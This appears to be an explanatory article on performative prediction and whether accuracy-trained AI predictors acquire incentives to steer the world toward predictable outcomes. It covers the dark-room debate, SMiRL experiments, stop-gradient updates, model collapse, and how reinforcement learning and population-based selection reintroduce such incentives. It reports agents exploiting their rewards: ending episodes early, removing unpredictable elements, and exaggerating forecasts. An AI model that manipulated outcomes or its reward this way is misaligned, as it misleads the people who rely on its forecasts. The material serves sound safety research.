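Hudson and Treutlein describe a similar contrast between predictors that optimize their total score over a whole series of forecasts. A predictor that maximizes total accuracy does best with many easy questions, so it needs people to ask them, while one that minimizes total inaccuracy does better if the questions stop.

### The dark-room problem

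Neuroscientists and philosophers have a similar dispute about animals. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free-energy principle* holds that living things act to keep surprise low. Surprise is −ln of the probability that a creature's internal model gave to what it then sensed. (Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that the creature can compute.) This is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so a creature that minimizes surprise is like a predictor that maximizes its logarithmic score and can also move around. Critics object that such a creature would find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

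*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on the creature's model as well as on its sensations. A dark room minimizes H(s), the entropy of the sensations s, but creatures minimize H(s | m), their average surprise given the model m.

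Suppose an animal's model assigns a 95% chance to light and a 5% chance to darkness at any moment. Outdoors, where those figures are correct, its average surprise is 0.20 nats. In a dark room, its surprise is −ln 0.05, or 3.00 nats, so the animal leaves. Cave-dwelling animals stay in the dark because their models evolved for caves.

Thornton, the theorist, replies that almost any behaviour can then count as reducing surprise. He imagines camera robots at a football match when a pink elephant walks onto the pitch. A robot that models only the statistics of its images registers little surprise at a pink blob and does nothing. One whose model predicts fine texture everywhere wanders off until it finds a tartan flag in a back room. One that models football and social norms flees. The robots have the same objective but different models, much as predictors scored the same way can have different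 things to forecast.

Friston's answer also requires a model that resists evidence. An animal that kept revising its model to fit its experience would eventually expect darkness, and its surprise in the dark room would fall almost to zero. Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, argue that hunger wouldn't drive it out either, because hunger is predictable. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who imagines lying there with his eyes shut: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". The animal might leave because it predicts that it doesn't linger in dark rooms, but they say this explanation is either false or so flexible that it could account for any behaviour.

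Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) replied in *Controlled Optimism* that creatures make optimistic predictions, such as that their blood sugar will be adequate even in a famine, and act to make them true. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) replied in *Curious Inferences* that a creature must explore now to keep surprise low in the long run, even if exploring is surprising.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, reject both replies. They doubt that anyone would stay in the dark room even if a drip and a thermostat met every bodily need. They argue that calling a prediction optimistic already assumes that the creature wants something other than low surprise. They add that people sometimes try to prevent what they pessimistically predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may ask friends to stop them, whereas a pure surprise-minimizer should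 drink to be right. They also object that Seth and colleagues, in their reply about exploration, never specify how long the long run is, and that people replay favourite songs from which they have nothing left to learn.

Whoever is right about animals, the proposed solutions to the dark-room problem don't help much with AI predictors. One solution relies on expectations that barely change with evidence, but training for accuracy adjusts a predictor's expectations to fit whatever outcomes it sees. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) similarly argues that Friston's solution needs built-in expectations, which artificial agents rewarded only for low surprise don't have. The other solution is curiosity, which lasts only while there is something useful to learn. And the drinker asks friends for help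 because he wants more than to be right, but a predictor that only maximizes accuracy has no other goal.

### What surprise-minimizing agents learned to do

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL* ("surprise minimizing reinforcement learning"), built artificial agents whose only goal was to avoid surprise. Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. At each step, a simple statistical model used the situations the agent had met so far in that episode to estimate the probability of the new one. The agent's reward was the logarithm of that probability.

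SMiRL rewards familiarity, which is not quite the same as predictability. The hands of a clock are easy to forecast, but they keep moving to new positions, so a SMiRL agent would earn more reward if they stopped. The experiments therefore give agents a stronger incentive to keep things unchanged than an ordinary accuracy score would.

Even so, many of the agents learned useful behaviour. In a small version of the game Tetris, the agent reached near-perfect play with no losses, matching an agent trained directly on the penalty for losing. In two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. Simulated two-legged robots learned to brace themselves at a cliff edge and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit them. The table gives the estimated entropy of the situations that different agents met, averaged over three runs. (The estimates can be negative when the quantities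 are continuous.)

| Game | Random play | Novelty-seeking agent | Surprise-minimizing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom, DefendTheLine | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
| Berzerk | 180.0 | 197.2 | 177.1 |
| River Raid | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

Berseth and colleagues selected the first three games because trouble arises in them whatever the player does. Keeping such a game predictable takes skill, and losing leads to unfamiliar scenes. In Berzerk and River Raid, which are ordinary Atari games, the method reduced entropy only slightly or not at all.

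The good results also depended on how the researchers handled death. At first, the Doom agents learned to end each episode as soon as possible, because this returned them to a familiar opening scene. Berseth and colleagues had to make them invulnerable to prevent this. The Tetris agent could keep entropy low by piling its pieces into a single tower and losing quickly, so the researchers made the game reset after a loss while the episode continued. Survival became the low-surprise choice only after these changes. The robots were less sensitive to how falls were handled, and learned to avoid falling from the cliff and the pedestal even when a fall didn't end the episode.

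The researchers used another game to test whether a surprising transition would deter an agent from reaching a calm state. Enemies chased the agent through a house with a safe room, and the doors on the way there changed position every episode. The trained agent accepted more surprise early on in exchange for much less later, so a surprising transition doesn't necessarily deter an agent. But it found the safe room only after the researchers added a reward for visiting new places, because it didn't explore enough without one.

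Berseth and colleagues also gave the Tetris agent expectations in advance by starting its history with a picture of a checkerboard or a box. The agent then arranged its pieces to resemble that picture. This is close to Friston's answer to the dark-room problem, except that the expectation came from people rather than evolution.

A newer paper, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to testing the fear about predictable worlds. It put surprise-minimizing agents in two simple grid worlds. In a static maze, the agent stood still and never looked for the exit. In a field of randomly moving butterflies, it chased and caught them, because each catch left fewer moving things to change the scene. An agent rewarded for more surprise found its way through the maze and left the butterflies alone.

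Catching a butterfly counts as a success in the game, but the surprise-minimizing agent was not rewarded for its score. It removed the butterflies because they moved unpredictably, and safety researchers fear that a predictor would do roughly the same to people. However, the agent could act on the butterflies directly and was explicitly rewarded for low surprise, so the result is better evidence about which worlds such a reward favours than about whether a forecaster would try to create them.

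Furutanpey and Dustdar propose a reward that aims to work in both of these grid worlds. The reward is the agent's information gain, the part of its expected surprise that learning could remove, minus a penalty for randomness that learning can't remove. The agent explores as long as it has something to learn. Once it has learned how a region works, only the penalty remains, which steers it toward steadier situations. Curiosity therefore delays the preference for steadier situations without removing it, although here the designers added that preference on purpose.

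A preference for steadiness is useful in some settings. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulated controller that uses prices to influence energy demand. Its designers added the SMiRL reward, with a weight of 0.12, to the controller's usual reward for managing energy use. Consumption became more consistent than under the usual reward alone, which is what people generally want from a power system.

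## What gradient descent on observed outcomes does

SMiRL and similar methods reward an agent for the situations it brings about, but developers usually train a predictor by adjusting it after each forecast so that it would have given the observed outcome a somewhat higher probability. The main reply to the argument about predictable worlds is that this adjustment does not reward the predictor for having made the outcome easier to forecast.

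### Fitting outcomes and influencing them

Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces its loss, or equivalently most raises its score. As the forecast p of a yes-or-no event rises, its expected score changes at the rate derived earlier:

g′(p) (f(p) − p) + g(p) f′(p)

The expression before the plus sign is the fitting term, which pulls the forecast toward accuracy, and the expression after it is the influence term. Here g(p) is the forecast's score if the event happens minus its score if the event doesn't, so the influence term is large when the forecast would score much better under one outcome than the other and can make that outcome more likely.

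An ordinary supervised update contains only the fitting term. Suppose the newspaper's AI is trained on the quadratic score and forecasts a bank run at 90%, the upper fixed point in the bank example. A slightly higher forecast would have improved the score at a rate of 0.4 when a run happens and lowered it at a rate of 3.6 when one doesn't. Runs follow nine times out of ten, so the average is 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 3.6 = 0, and training leaves the forecast where it is.

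The true slope of the expected score at 90% is 1.02. The predictor scores 0.98 if there is a run and −0.62 if there isn't, a difference of 1.6, and each extra point of forecast makes a run 0.64 points more likely. Multiplying 1.6 by 0.64 gives the influence term, about 1.02. The update leaves this term out because it is calculated with each outcome held fixed.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in general, the supervised update averaged over the outcomes a forecast produces is exactly the fitting term. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe the update as having a *stop-gradient*, which means that the calculation uses the current value of the real probability f(p) but treats it as a constant, as if it didn't depend on the forecast. The update leaves out the influence term because it differentiates the score of each observed outcome before averaging.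 Policy-gradient methods from reinforcement learning include that term because they differentiate the average score, which is taken over probabilities that depend on the forecast.

The two calculations can point in opposite directions. Under the logarithmic score, the best report in the bank example is about 97.3%, where the fitting term is about −1.35 and the influence term about +1.35. A predictor that followed the whole gradient would stay there because the two terms cancel. Ordinary updates include only the fitting term, so they would move the predictor back to 90% and lower its average score.

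The same reasoning applies when a predictor's forecast today makes tomorrow easier to predict. Tomorrow's update depends on how accurately the model forecast tomorrow's outcome, and it doesn't reinforce the earlier forecast for making that outcome easier to predict. A forecast distorted to influence tomorrow is also less accurate today, so today's update corrects it. For example, a camera is normally unlikely to record a speech that would make its listeners very predictable, so a model that started to predict such a speech would at first be wrong more often.

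### Where retraining leads

A model that changes its own data soon needs retraining. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied this cycle in the paper that introduced performative prediction to machine learning. In their simplest procedure, *repeated risk minimization*, a developer deploys a model, collects the outcomes that follow, finds the model that best fits those outcomes, and deploys it. The procedure settles only on a performatively stable model, which is one that is already the best fit to the outcomes it produces.

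Their main example is a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads has a 70% chance when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that chance by a quarter of a point. A model fitted to flips made under a 50% forecast will predict 70%. Under that forecast, heads comes up 75% of the time, so the next model predicts 75% and the one after that 76.25%. The forecasts settle at about 76.7%, where they match the real chance of heads. Retraining therefore doesn't reach the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, which is 90% and would make the real chance 80%.

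When a predictor forecasts a single probability and is refitted exactly, each new forecast equals f of the old one. Treutlein and Hudson note that the forecasts converge from any starting point if changing the forecast always changes the real probability by a smaller amount. The bank example doesn't meet this condition, because around 60% each extra percentage point of forecast adds 1.225 points to the real probability. The table shows what retraining does on either side of 60%.

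| Rounds of retraining | Starting at 55% | Starting at 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 65.0% |
| 5 | 45.4% | 72.1% |
| 10 | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| 15 | 10.4% | 88.7% |

The two series end at 10% and 90%, which earn equal scores, so the score could not have determined which one retraining reached. Even when the scores differ, the starting point alone determines where retraining ends. For example, if the outer fixed points were at 30% and 98% and the middle one stayed at 60%, a response function of the same shape would still move a forecast of 55% down to 30%. A predictor that maximized its expected logarithmic score would instead select 98%, which earns the higher score.

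A stop-gradient removes the pressure toward predictable outcomes, but the predictor can still settle on a bad one. If a newspaper's first model happened to forecast a 65% chance of a bank run, retraining would raise the chance of a run to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson therefore think that predictors with a stop-gradient are safer mainly where the only fixed point is acceptable, or where a fixed point picked more or less arbitrarily would probably be fine. They would prefer predictors that forecast only things their forecasts can't influence.

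They also describe the difference as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses the forecast, and the other sets the oracle's beliefs about the world to match the forecast's effects. If each part responds to the other's current choice, the only stable outcomes are fixed points. If the forecasting part moves first and anticipates how the beliefs will change, it chooses the performatively optimal forecast instead. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether the oracle's training or design lets the forecasting part move first.

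### Regret, and whose outcomes count

Retraining can also fail to settle on a forecast. Farina and Perdomo recall an example in which an outcome is 1 if the forecast is at most one half and 0 otherwise. A developer who refits only to the latest outcomes will alternate between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. If the developer refits to all past outcomes, the forecasts move toward one half and stay close to it.

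This is a case of a much more general result, which *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves using *regret*. A learner's regret is how much better the best fixed model would have scored on the outcomes that occurred. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its average regret per round shrinks to zero. The paper shows that if a developer runs any such algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the resulting mixture is approximately stable, with an error no larger than the average regret. For gradient descent on convex losses, this bound shrinks as one over the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve it.

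The theorem holds however people respond to forecasts. Earlier results required the response to be smooth and weak, which excluded ordinary cases. For example, schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. Graduation rates jump at that cutoff, so a tiny change in a forecast can greatly change the outcome. Farina and Perdomo say their result explains why common methods such as gradient descent prevent runaway feedback loops.

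The guarantee for gradient descent is less reassuring for large AI systems because it covers convex losses, and the loss of a deep neural network is not convex in its parameters. It also applies to a random mixture of all the models produced so far, whereas companies normally deploy the latest one. The theorem also leaves out the practical choice of when to deploy. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) considers a learner that must decide, after each new observation, whether to deploy an updated model or keep collecting data under the old one. Deploying too often can shift the outcomes so much that learning never converges.

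Having no regret leads to stability only because the rival model is scored on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced. In the bank example, a predictor that always predicts 90% has no regret, because a rival that always predicts 100% would have scored worse on the same outcomes. If the rival were scored on the outcomes its own published forecast would have produced, the predictor's regret would be 0.072 points per round under the quadratic score. Treutlein and Hudson point out that Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) define regret in this second way, and that learners with no regret in that sense approach the performatively optimal forecast.

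Treutlein and Hudson link regret to honesty when rivals are scored on the learner's own outcomes. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a predictor's average regret goes to zero exactly when its average forecasting error does. Their rival is stronger than a fixed model because it is given the real probability each time, though not the outcome. The predictor could have no regret without settling on one forecast, for example by moving between several fixed points.

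### An argument that its author withdrew

A note later added to the top of *Predictors as Agents* explains why a predictor would not, after all, pick the fixed point that is easiest to predict. In the note's example, a generative model, which produces samples from its own forecast, chooses between two self-fulfilling predictions, A and B. The model currently gives A a 70% probability and B 30%, and B is easier to predict well.

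Because the predictions are self-fulfilling, A happens 70% of the time and B 30%. Training makes the model match those frequencies, which it already does. More training may make it more accurate about what happens within A, but, as *Predictors as Agents* puts it, "It won't increase the fraction of B".

Numbers make it possible to see what each term does. Suppose that even a perfect model loses 2 nats on the unpredictable details of A and 0.5 nats on those of B. If a is the weight on A, the expected loss is

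−a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + 2a + 0.5(1 − a)

At a = 0.7, the loss is 2.16 nats, of which 0.61 comes from not knowing which outcome will occur and 1.55 from the details. If the model always predicted B, and so always brought B about, the loss would be 0.5 nats.

A supervised update on an occurrence of A raises the weight on A at a rate of 1/0.7, and an update on an occurrence of B lowers it at a rate of 1/0.3. A occurs 70% of the time and B 30%, so the average is

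0.7 × (1/0.7) − 0.3 × (1/0.3) = 0

The losses of 2 and 0.5 don't appear in this calculation. They don't depend on the weight the model puts on A, so they drop out when one differentiates the score of a given outcome. This holds at any weight, not just 70/30.

The influence term does include the losses. When A occurs, the model's score is ln 0.7 − 2, or −2.36. When B occurs, it is ln 0.3 − 0.5, or −1.70. Each extra point of weight on A makes A one point more likely, so the influence term is A's score minus B's, or −0.65. A learner that followed this term would shift weight from A to B, as the post originally predicted.

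Even that learner would not always end at the better outcome. If the weight on A is above about 82%, the slope is positive (+0.70 at 90%). Moving toward B at first makes it less certain which outcome will occur, and this adds more loss than B's simpler details remove. Because small steps uphill lead to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest, the learner would go all the way to A and a loss of 2 nats, although a loss of 0.5 was available at B.

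A capable network may search internally for a consistent forecast, but supervised updates adjust that search like any other part of the network. A change that makes the search end at B more often improves the score when B occurs and worsens it when A occurs, and at 70/30 the gains and losses cancel. A defender of the original post could argue that training will still favour networks whose search ends at easy outcomes. This argument works only if something other than these updates compares networks by their total scores after each has affected the world, or if a network acquires a preference for easy outcomes in some way that the updates neither reward nor remove.

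### Drift

The cancellation holds only on average. Suppose a developer refits the 70/30 model after every 100 outcomes, setting the weight on A to A's share of those outcomes. The first share will typically miss 70% by 4 or 5 points. If it is 74%, each outcome in the next round has a 74% chance of being A, because the forecast is self-fulfilling, and nothing pulls the weight back to 70%. The weight drifts until some round contains only one of the two outcomes. The model then gives the other outcome zero probability, so it never happens again.

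Each round leaves the weight on A unchanged on average, so the average over many runs stays at 70%. Since every run ends at 0% or 100%, 70% of runs must end with all the weight on A and 30% with all of it on B. Gradient steps behave similarly, but the exact odds depend on the step size and on how the network represents the probability. *Predictors as Agents* also predicts that the model will drift, probably toward A.

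Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, proves a very general version of this result, covering outcomes as complex as whole curves. A model that learns only from its own samples ends up producing a single outcome, and which one depends on chance. *Context Collapse* (2026) argues that researchers should look at what happens in almost every individual run, because averages can be less informative. In the 70/30 case, for example, the average is 70%, but no run ends there.

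Drift therefore reduces uncertainty without any incentive to do so. In the example, the average loss falls from 2.16 nats to 1.55 as the runs settle, but this doesn't show that the model has learned to steer. A model that steered for accuracy would have brought about B every time, or A every time if it started above 82% and followed the local slope. Under drift, most runs settle on A, the harder outcome to predict, because A was more common at the start.

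Biologists have studied this process for a century as *genetic drift*, the random loss of variants from a finite population. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that, in the simplest case, refitting a model to samples from its predecessor follows the standard equations for drift exactly. If each round uses n samples, the chance that two random draws differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n per round. In the 70/30 example, that chance starts at 42%. On average, it halves in about 69 rounds with 100 samples per round, and in about 690,000 rounds with a million.

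Larger samples slow the drift, and samples that grow fast enough can stop it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats recursive training as a random walk whose step size depends on the number of samples. If the developer in the example doubled the number of outcomes every round, starting from 100, the steps would shrink fast enough to preserve about 98% of the original variety indefinitely.

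Rare outcomes disappear first. An outcome with a 1% chance has a 37% chance of not occurring at all in 100 trials, and a model fitted to those trials would then give it zero probability. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) compares how quickly this early loss and total collapse happen in simple language models trained on a standard set of text. Older guarantees covered only total collapse, which could take on the order of a million rounds of training. The paper's bounds describe how the number of distinct words falls from one round to the next.

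Drift needs forecasts that are almost completely self-fulfilling. Borkar shows that if even a small share of the samples comes from an independent source, the model no longer collapses to one outcome. It keeps fluctuating, with the original probabilities as its long-run average. Gilestro works out how much variety survives, and finds that what matters is the number of independent samples in each round rather than their share of the total. As long as they are a minority, m of them preserve about

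2m / (2m + 1)

of the original variety. One per round preserves two thirds, and ten preserve 95%.

In forecasting, the independent samples are outcomes that would have happened whatever the forecast said. If 5% of the outcomes in each batch of 200 are independent, each round has ten of them, and drift has little effect even though the forecasts influence the other 95%. Most public forecasts influence a far smaller share of outcomes, so drift should be minor on most questions.

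It matters more when there are several separate fixed points. In the bank example, retraining moves forecasts near 10% or 90% back to those values, but a forecast near 60% can go either way. If the newspaper starts at 65% and refits to 100 outcomes, the first refit has roughly a one in ten chance of landing below 60%, and retraining from there usually leads to 10% instead of 90%.

### What learners find easy

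Language models trained on their own text are the extreme case of a self-fulfilling forecast, because the text that one model predicts becomes the text that the next one learns to predict. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality and variety *model collapse*. Their experiments can show whether real networks merely drift or are also biased toward particular outcomes.

Gilestro found biases in both directions. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items absent from their training data, so they lost variety more slowly than they would have through drift alone. A network that generates images of handwritten digits had the opposite bias and concentrated on its most common types of image. Trained only on its own output, it went from thirty types to one within fifteen generations. When real images made up about 10% of the training data, it kept all thirty.

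Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, looked for a more specific bias, toward simplicity. They drew on experiments in which each person learns from examples and then produces the examples for the next person. Theory predicts that the starting examples in such a chain gradually lose their influence, and that later examples come to reflect what the learners were already inclined to believe. In one earlier experiment with people, the chains reached simple rising straight lines within four generations, whatever relationship they started with.

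Guo and colleagues ran two language models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, through ten generations. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them, so every generation began with the same inclinations. Regular word forms became more common in English, German and Turkish. A measure of how consistently similar meanings took similar forms rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. These models are small by current standards, but the pattern supports the expectation in *Predictors as Agents*, after the retraction, that simpler fixed points would receive more weight.

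A process that is simple to learn can still be hard to predict. A model needs only a few flips of a fair coin to estimate the chance of heads at roughly 50%, yet each flip is as uncertain as a yes-or-no outcome can be. The original message and the key completely determine the digits of an encrypted message, but a model may never learn to predict them. A bias toward simplicity would favour regimented worlds over ones with intricate patterns, but it might favour worlds full of plain randomness just as much as regimented ones.

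Ease of learning can also change which outcomes occur. Suppose that one in ten of the model's forecasts of A is too garbled for anyone to carry out, and B happens instead. A then occurs only 90% as often as the model predicts, so retraining on observed outcomes lowers its weight from 70% to 63%, then to 57%, and to about 24% after ten rounds. The decline stops if the model learns to describe A properly. Each supervised update still only fits the model to observed outcomes. B gains because the response function makes forecasts of B come true more reliably, not because the score favors B.

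### Habits that people and predictors share

People can adapt to a predictor while it adapts to them. Suppose an app tells someone each day which lunch they are most likely to have. They choose pasta 40% of the time and several other dishes less often, so the app says pasta. If they follow the app 30% of the time and otherwise choose as before, pasta rises to 58%. If their habits shift to match and the process repeats, pasta rises to 71%, then 79%, and eventually they eat almost nothing else. The app correctly identified the most likely lunch every time, and nobody rewarded it for making lunch predictable.

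Pasta wins because it was already the favourite and the app announces only the most likely dish. If the app instead picked dishes at random with the probabilities in its forecast, it would suggest pasta 40% of the time, and on average the person would keep choosing pasta 40% of the time. The score plays no part in either case.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a similar loop for beliefs. In its mathematical model, many users each make noisy measurements of the same quantity and consult an AI adviser whose answer combines their beliefs. The users treat this answer as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. The group becomes certain of a false value if the number of users, multiplied by the adviser's trust in them and by their trust in the adviser, is greater than 1. Below that threshold, the group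 finds the true value.

With 100 users, the threshold requires only that each side give the other's stated beliefs slightly more than a tenth of full weight. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to trust a summary less when it covers more people, so very large groups won't necessarily meet the threshold. The condition also depends on users not realizing where the adviser's opinions come from, because users who knew could discount the part that only repeated their own beliefs.

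Qiu and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-4.1-Nano play both an adviser and 100 people with opinions on contested topics. On one topic the initial opinions formed two camps, and after 200 rounds almost everyone held nearly the same view. They also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The variety of concepts in users' messages dropped suddenly after new GPT versions came out and stayed lower, although in some cases variety grew over time. New versions may also have attracted different users or encouraged different uses, so the drops are only suggestive evidence of a feedback loop.

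Selecting which generated text to keep can counteract this narrowing. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, separates drift from *selection*, the publishing, ranking and checking that determine which generated text later models learn from. Text settles into a shallow state if publication merely reflects what is already common, but richer structure can last if publication rewards quality, correctness or novelty. Guo and colleagues found something similar when they kept 70% of the passages in each generation. Keeping the passages that another model scored best on reading-comprehension and summarization tasks sustained the link between meaning and form, while keeping a random 70% did not.

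## Training methods that reward influence on outcomes

Supervised updates leave out the influence term because they treat each observed outcome as fixed. A training method includes the term when it compares the scores of different forecasts after each has affected the world. Reinforcement learning can do this, and so can a developer who keeps whichever model scored best in deployment.

### Reinforcement learning on accuracy

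Policy-gradient reinforcement learning treats a forecast as an action. The model samples a forecast p, the outcome arrives, and the forecast's score becomes a reward R. The update then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) ∇ ln π(p)

Here π(p) is the probability that the model announces p, ∇ ln π(p) is the direction that makes announcing p more likely, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Forecasts whose reward exceeds the baseline become more common.

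Treutlein and Hudson point out that the reward depends on the outcome that follows the announcement of p, so on average the update moves toward a higher true expected score, including the part due to p's influence on the outcome.

Suppose the newspaper's AI in the bank example announces 90% half the time and 100% the other half. Under the quadratic score, its 90% forecasts average 0.82 and its 100% forecasts average 0.892. Training therefore makes the 100% forecast more common, even though 90% is the honest one.

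Learning this takes many trials because single outcomes are a noisy guide to averages. It would take more than 300 trials of each forecast for the gap of 0.072 to reach twice its standard error. Distant fixed points can be told apart with far fewer trials. With fixed points at 30% and 98%, the average scores are 0.58 and 0.96, and about six trials of each would give the same confidence. A predictor trained on a modest number of influential forecasts would probably learn to prefer the more predictable fixed point before it learned to exaggerate.

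### Comparing forecasts on the same outcome

Many language-model forecasters are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a variant, which can change this result. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, the model makes four separate forecasts for each event. Once the outcome is known, each forecast gets a logarithmic score, and the baseline is the average of the four scores.

All four forecasts are scored on the same outcome, so its uncertainty lowers their scores equally, and only their relative errors affect the comparison. If a group in the bank example contains forecasts of 90% and 100%, again under the quadratic score, the honest forecast of 90% scores higher on average whichever one the newspaper publishes. If it publishes 90%, that forecast averages 0.82 and the unpublished 100% averages 0.80. If it publishes 100%, that forecast averages 0.892 and the unpublished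 90% averages 0.894.

With fixed points at 30% and 98%, this kind of comparison would favour whichever of the two the model already announced more often. Much as in ordinary retraining, the starting point determines the result, and the predictable outcome gets no advantage. The cancellation is imperfect when the sampled forecasts differ widely, because the published forecast can pull the outcome toward itself and away from the others. There is no cancellation if the baseline is an average over other questions, or if the developer shows each sampled forecast to a different audience and scores it on what that audience did.

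The original GRPO divides each difference by the spread of scores in the group, so a small lead counts as much as a large one. If a group contains only forecasts of 90% and 100%, the 100% forecast gains whenever a run happens, which is at least nine times in ten. Training would therefore exaggerate forecasts even if nobody read them. With fixed points at 30% and 98%, a model that initially announced each equally often would drift toward 98%. The forecasting company Mantic leaves out this division, according to Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

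### Learned values and estimated gradients

A learner can instead try forecasts at random and keep a running average of the score each one receives. Treutlein and Hudson note that each average converges to the forecast's expected score, including the forecast's own effect on the outcome, so the forecast with the highest average is performatively optimal.

This method can find options that a policy gradient would miss. In the bank example with the quadratic score, a policy-gradient learner that started near 10% and sampled only nearby forecasts would settle at about 3%. A learner with the full set of averages would choose 100%.

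Other methods deliberately restore the influence term. Treutlein and Hudson cite a 2021 paper by Izzo and colleagues as an example of work that estimates the full gradient to reach performatively optimal points. With the biased coin from the previous section, a developer could publish two different forecasts, see how often heads follows each, and work out how much each added percentage point in the forecast raises the actual chance of heads. The developer could then calculate the influence term and add it to the ordinary update, which would move the forecast from the stable point to the optimal 90%.

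### Choosing models by their accuracy in use

Even if no gradient update includes the influence term, the developer can reintroduce it by selecting among models. Suppose a company runs 20 copies of a supervised forecaster in 20 national markets, each with fixed points at 30% and 98%. Small initial differences lead twelve copies to 30% and eight to 98%. Every copy's forecast matches the true probability in its market, but the copies at 98% score higher because their outcomes are more predictable. If the company replaces the low scorers with copies of the high scorers, all 20 markets end up at 98%.

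The same thing can happen when a company uses live accuracy to pick training checkpoints or hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). Treutlein and Hudson describe a search over learning algorithms that judges each by its total loss over an episode, and so would prefer algorithms that take account of their forecasts' effects. Fine-tuning a model on its own successful forecasts is a related form of selection. Suppose forecasts of 60% and 98% would both be self-fulfilling. If the developer keeps only the forecasts that gave the actual outcome more than an even chance, it will keep 60% of the 60% forecasts and 98% of the 98% forecasts.

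A developer can avoid this by testing all candidates on the same past questions, since none of them could have affected the answers. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) draws a similar distinction for chatbots. An offline benchmark gives every model the same tasks, while a live A/B test gives different users different models and lets users choose what to ask. In a live test, a model can look better because it suggested easy follow-up tasks and its users attempted fewer hard ones. But live tests can reveal improvements that users need time to discover, so companies have good reasons to keep running them.

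### The experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection of this kind changes what small learners do. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the learner behaves as though the incentive were absent, and they asked which training methods would reveal it.

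Their main method of selection was population-based training. It trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, and then randomly varies the copies' hyperparameters. Because it copies the learned parameters as well as the hyperparameters, it selects directly for behaviour.

In the first test, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the most accurate forecast for each was zero. But a forecast above 0.5 for one number removed all the variation from the other in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a forecast just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next.

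In the second test, a learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating in the current round but reduced the next round's reward by a full point, so always cooperating averaged 0 points a round and always defecting averaged −0.5. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its current reward, so it should have defected.

In both tests, the learners almost never sacrificed present reward for future reward without population-based training, but often did with it, especially when the population was large and selection was frequent. In the second test this happened even when selection followed every round and used only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this is because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit. A lone defector among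 cooperators earns 0.5 while they earn 0, and population-based training copies it, but in the following round the original defector's reward falls to −0.5.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers also tried two other algorithms on the game. The first replaced population-based training with a policy gradient on the total reward of the last few rounds, and it produced cooperation only when the total covered more than one round. The second was Q-learning, which learns a value for each action and involves no selection. It learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but this depended on a starting memory and a starting state that the researchers had set by hand. Without them, it always defected.

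Their third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click. Users became more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and types of user who liked what they saw visited more often. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps.

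Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, those under selection caused more change than equally accurate ones without it, while below 60% they caused less. This fits the idea that only fairly good predictors can exploit the incentive. The simulation guaranteed some drift with or without selection, and the pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

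The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a learner makes its environment easier to predict, the next learner placed there gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its level without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% in the worst case, with ten learners and selection after every round. On the simulated news site, context swapping did not significantly change the drift under selection, and it mainly slowed learning when there was no selection. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site become different over time, so a recommender suited to one may not suit another.

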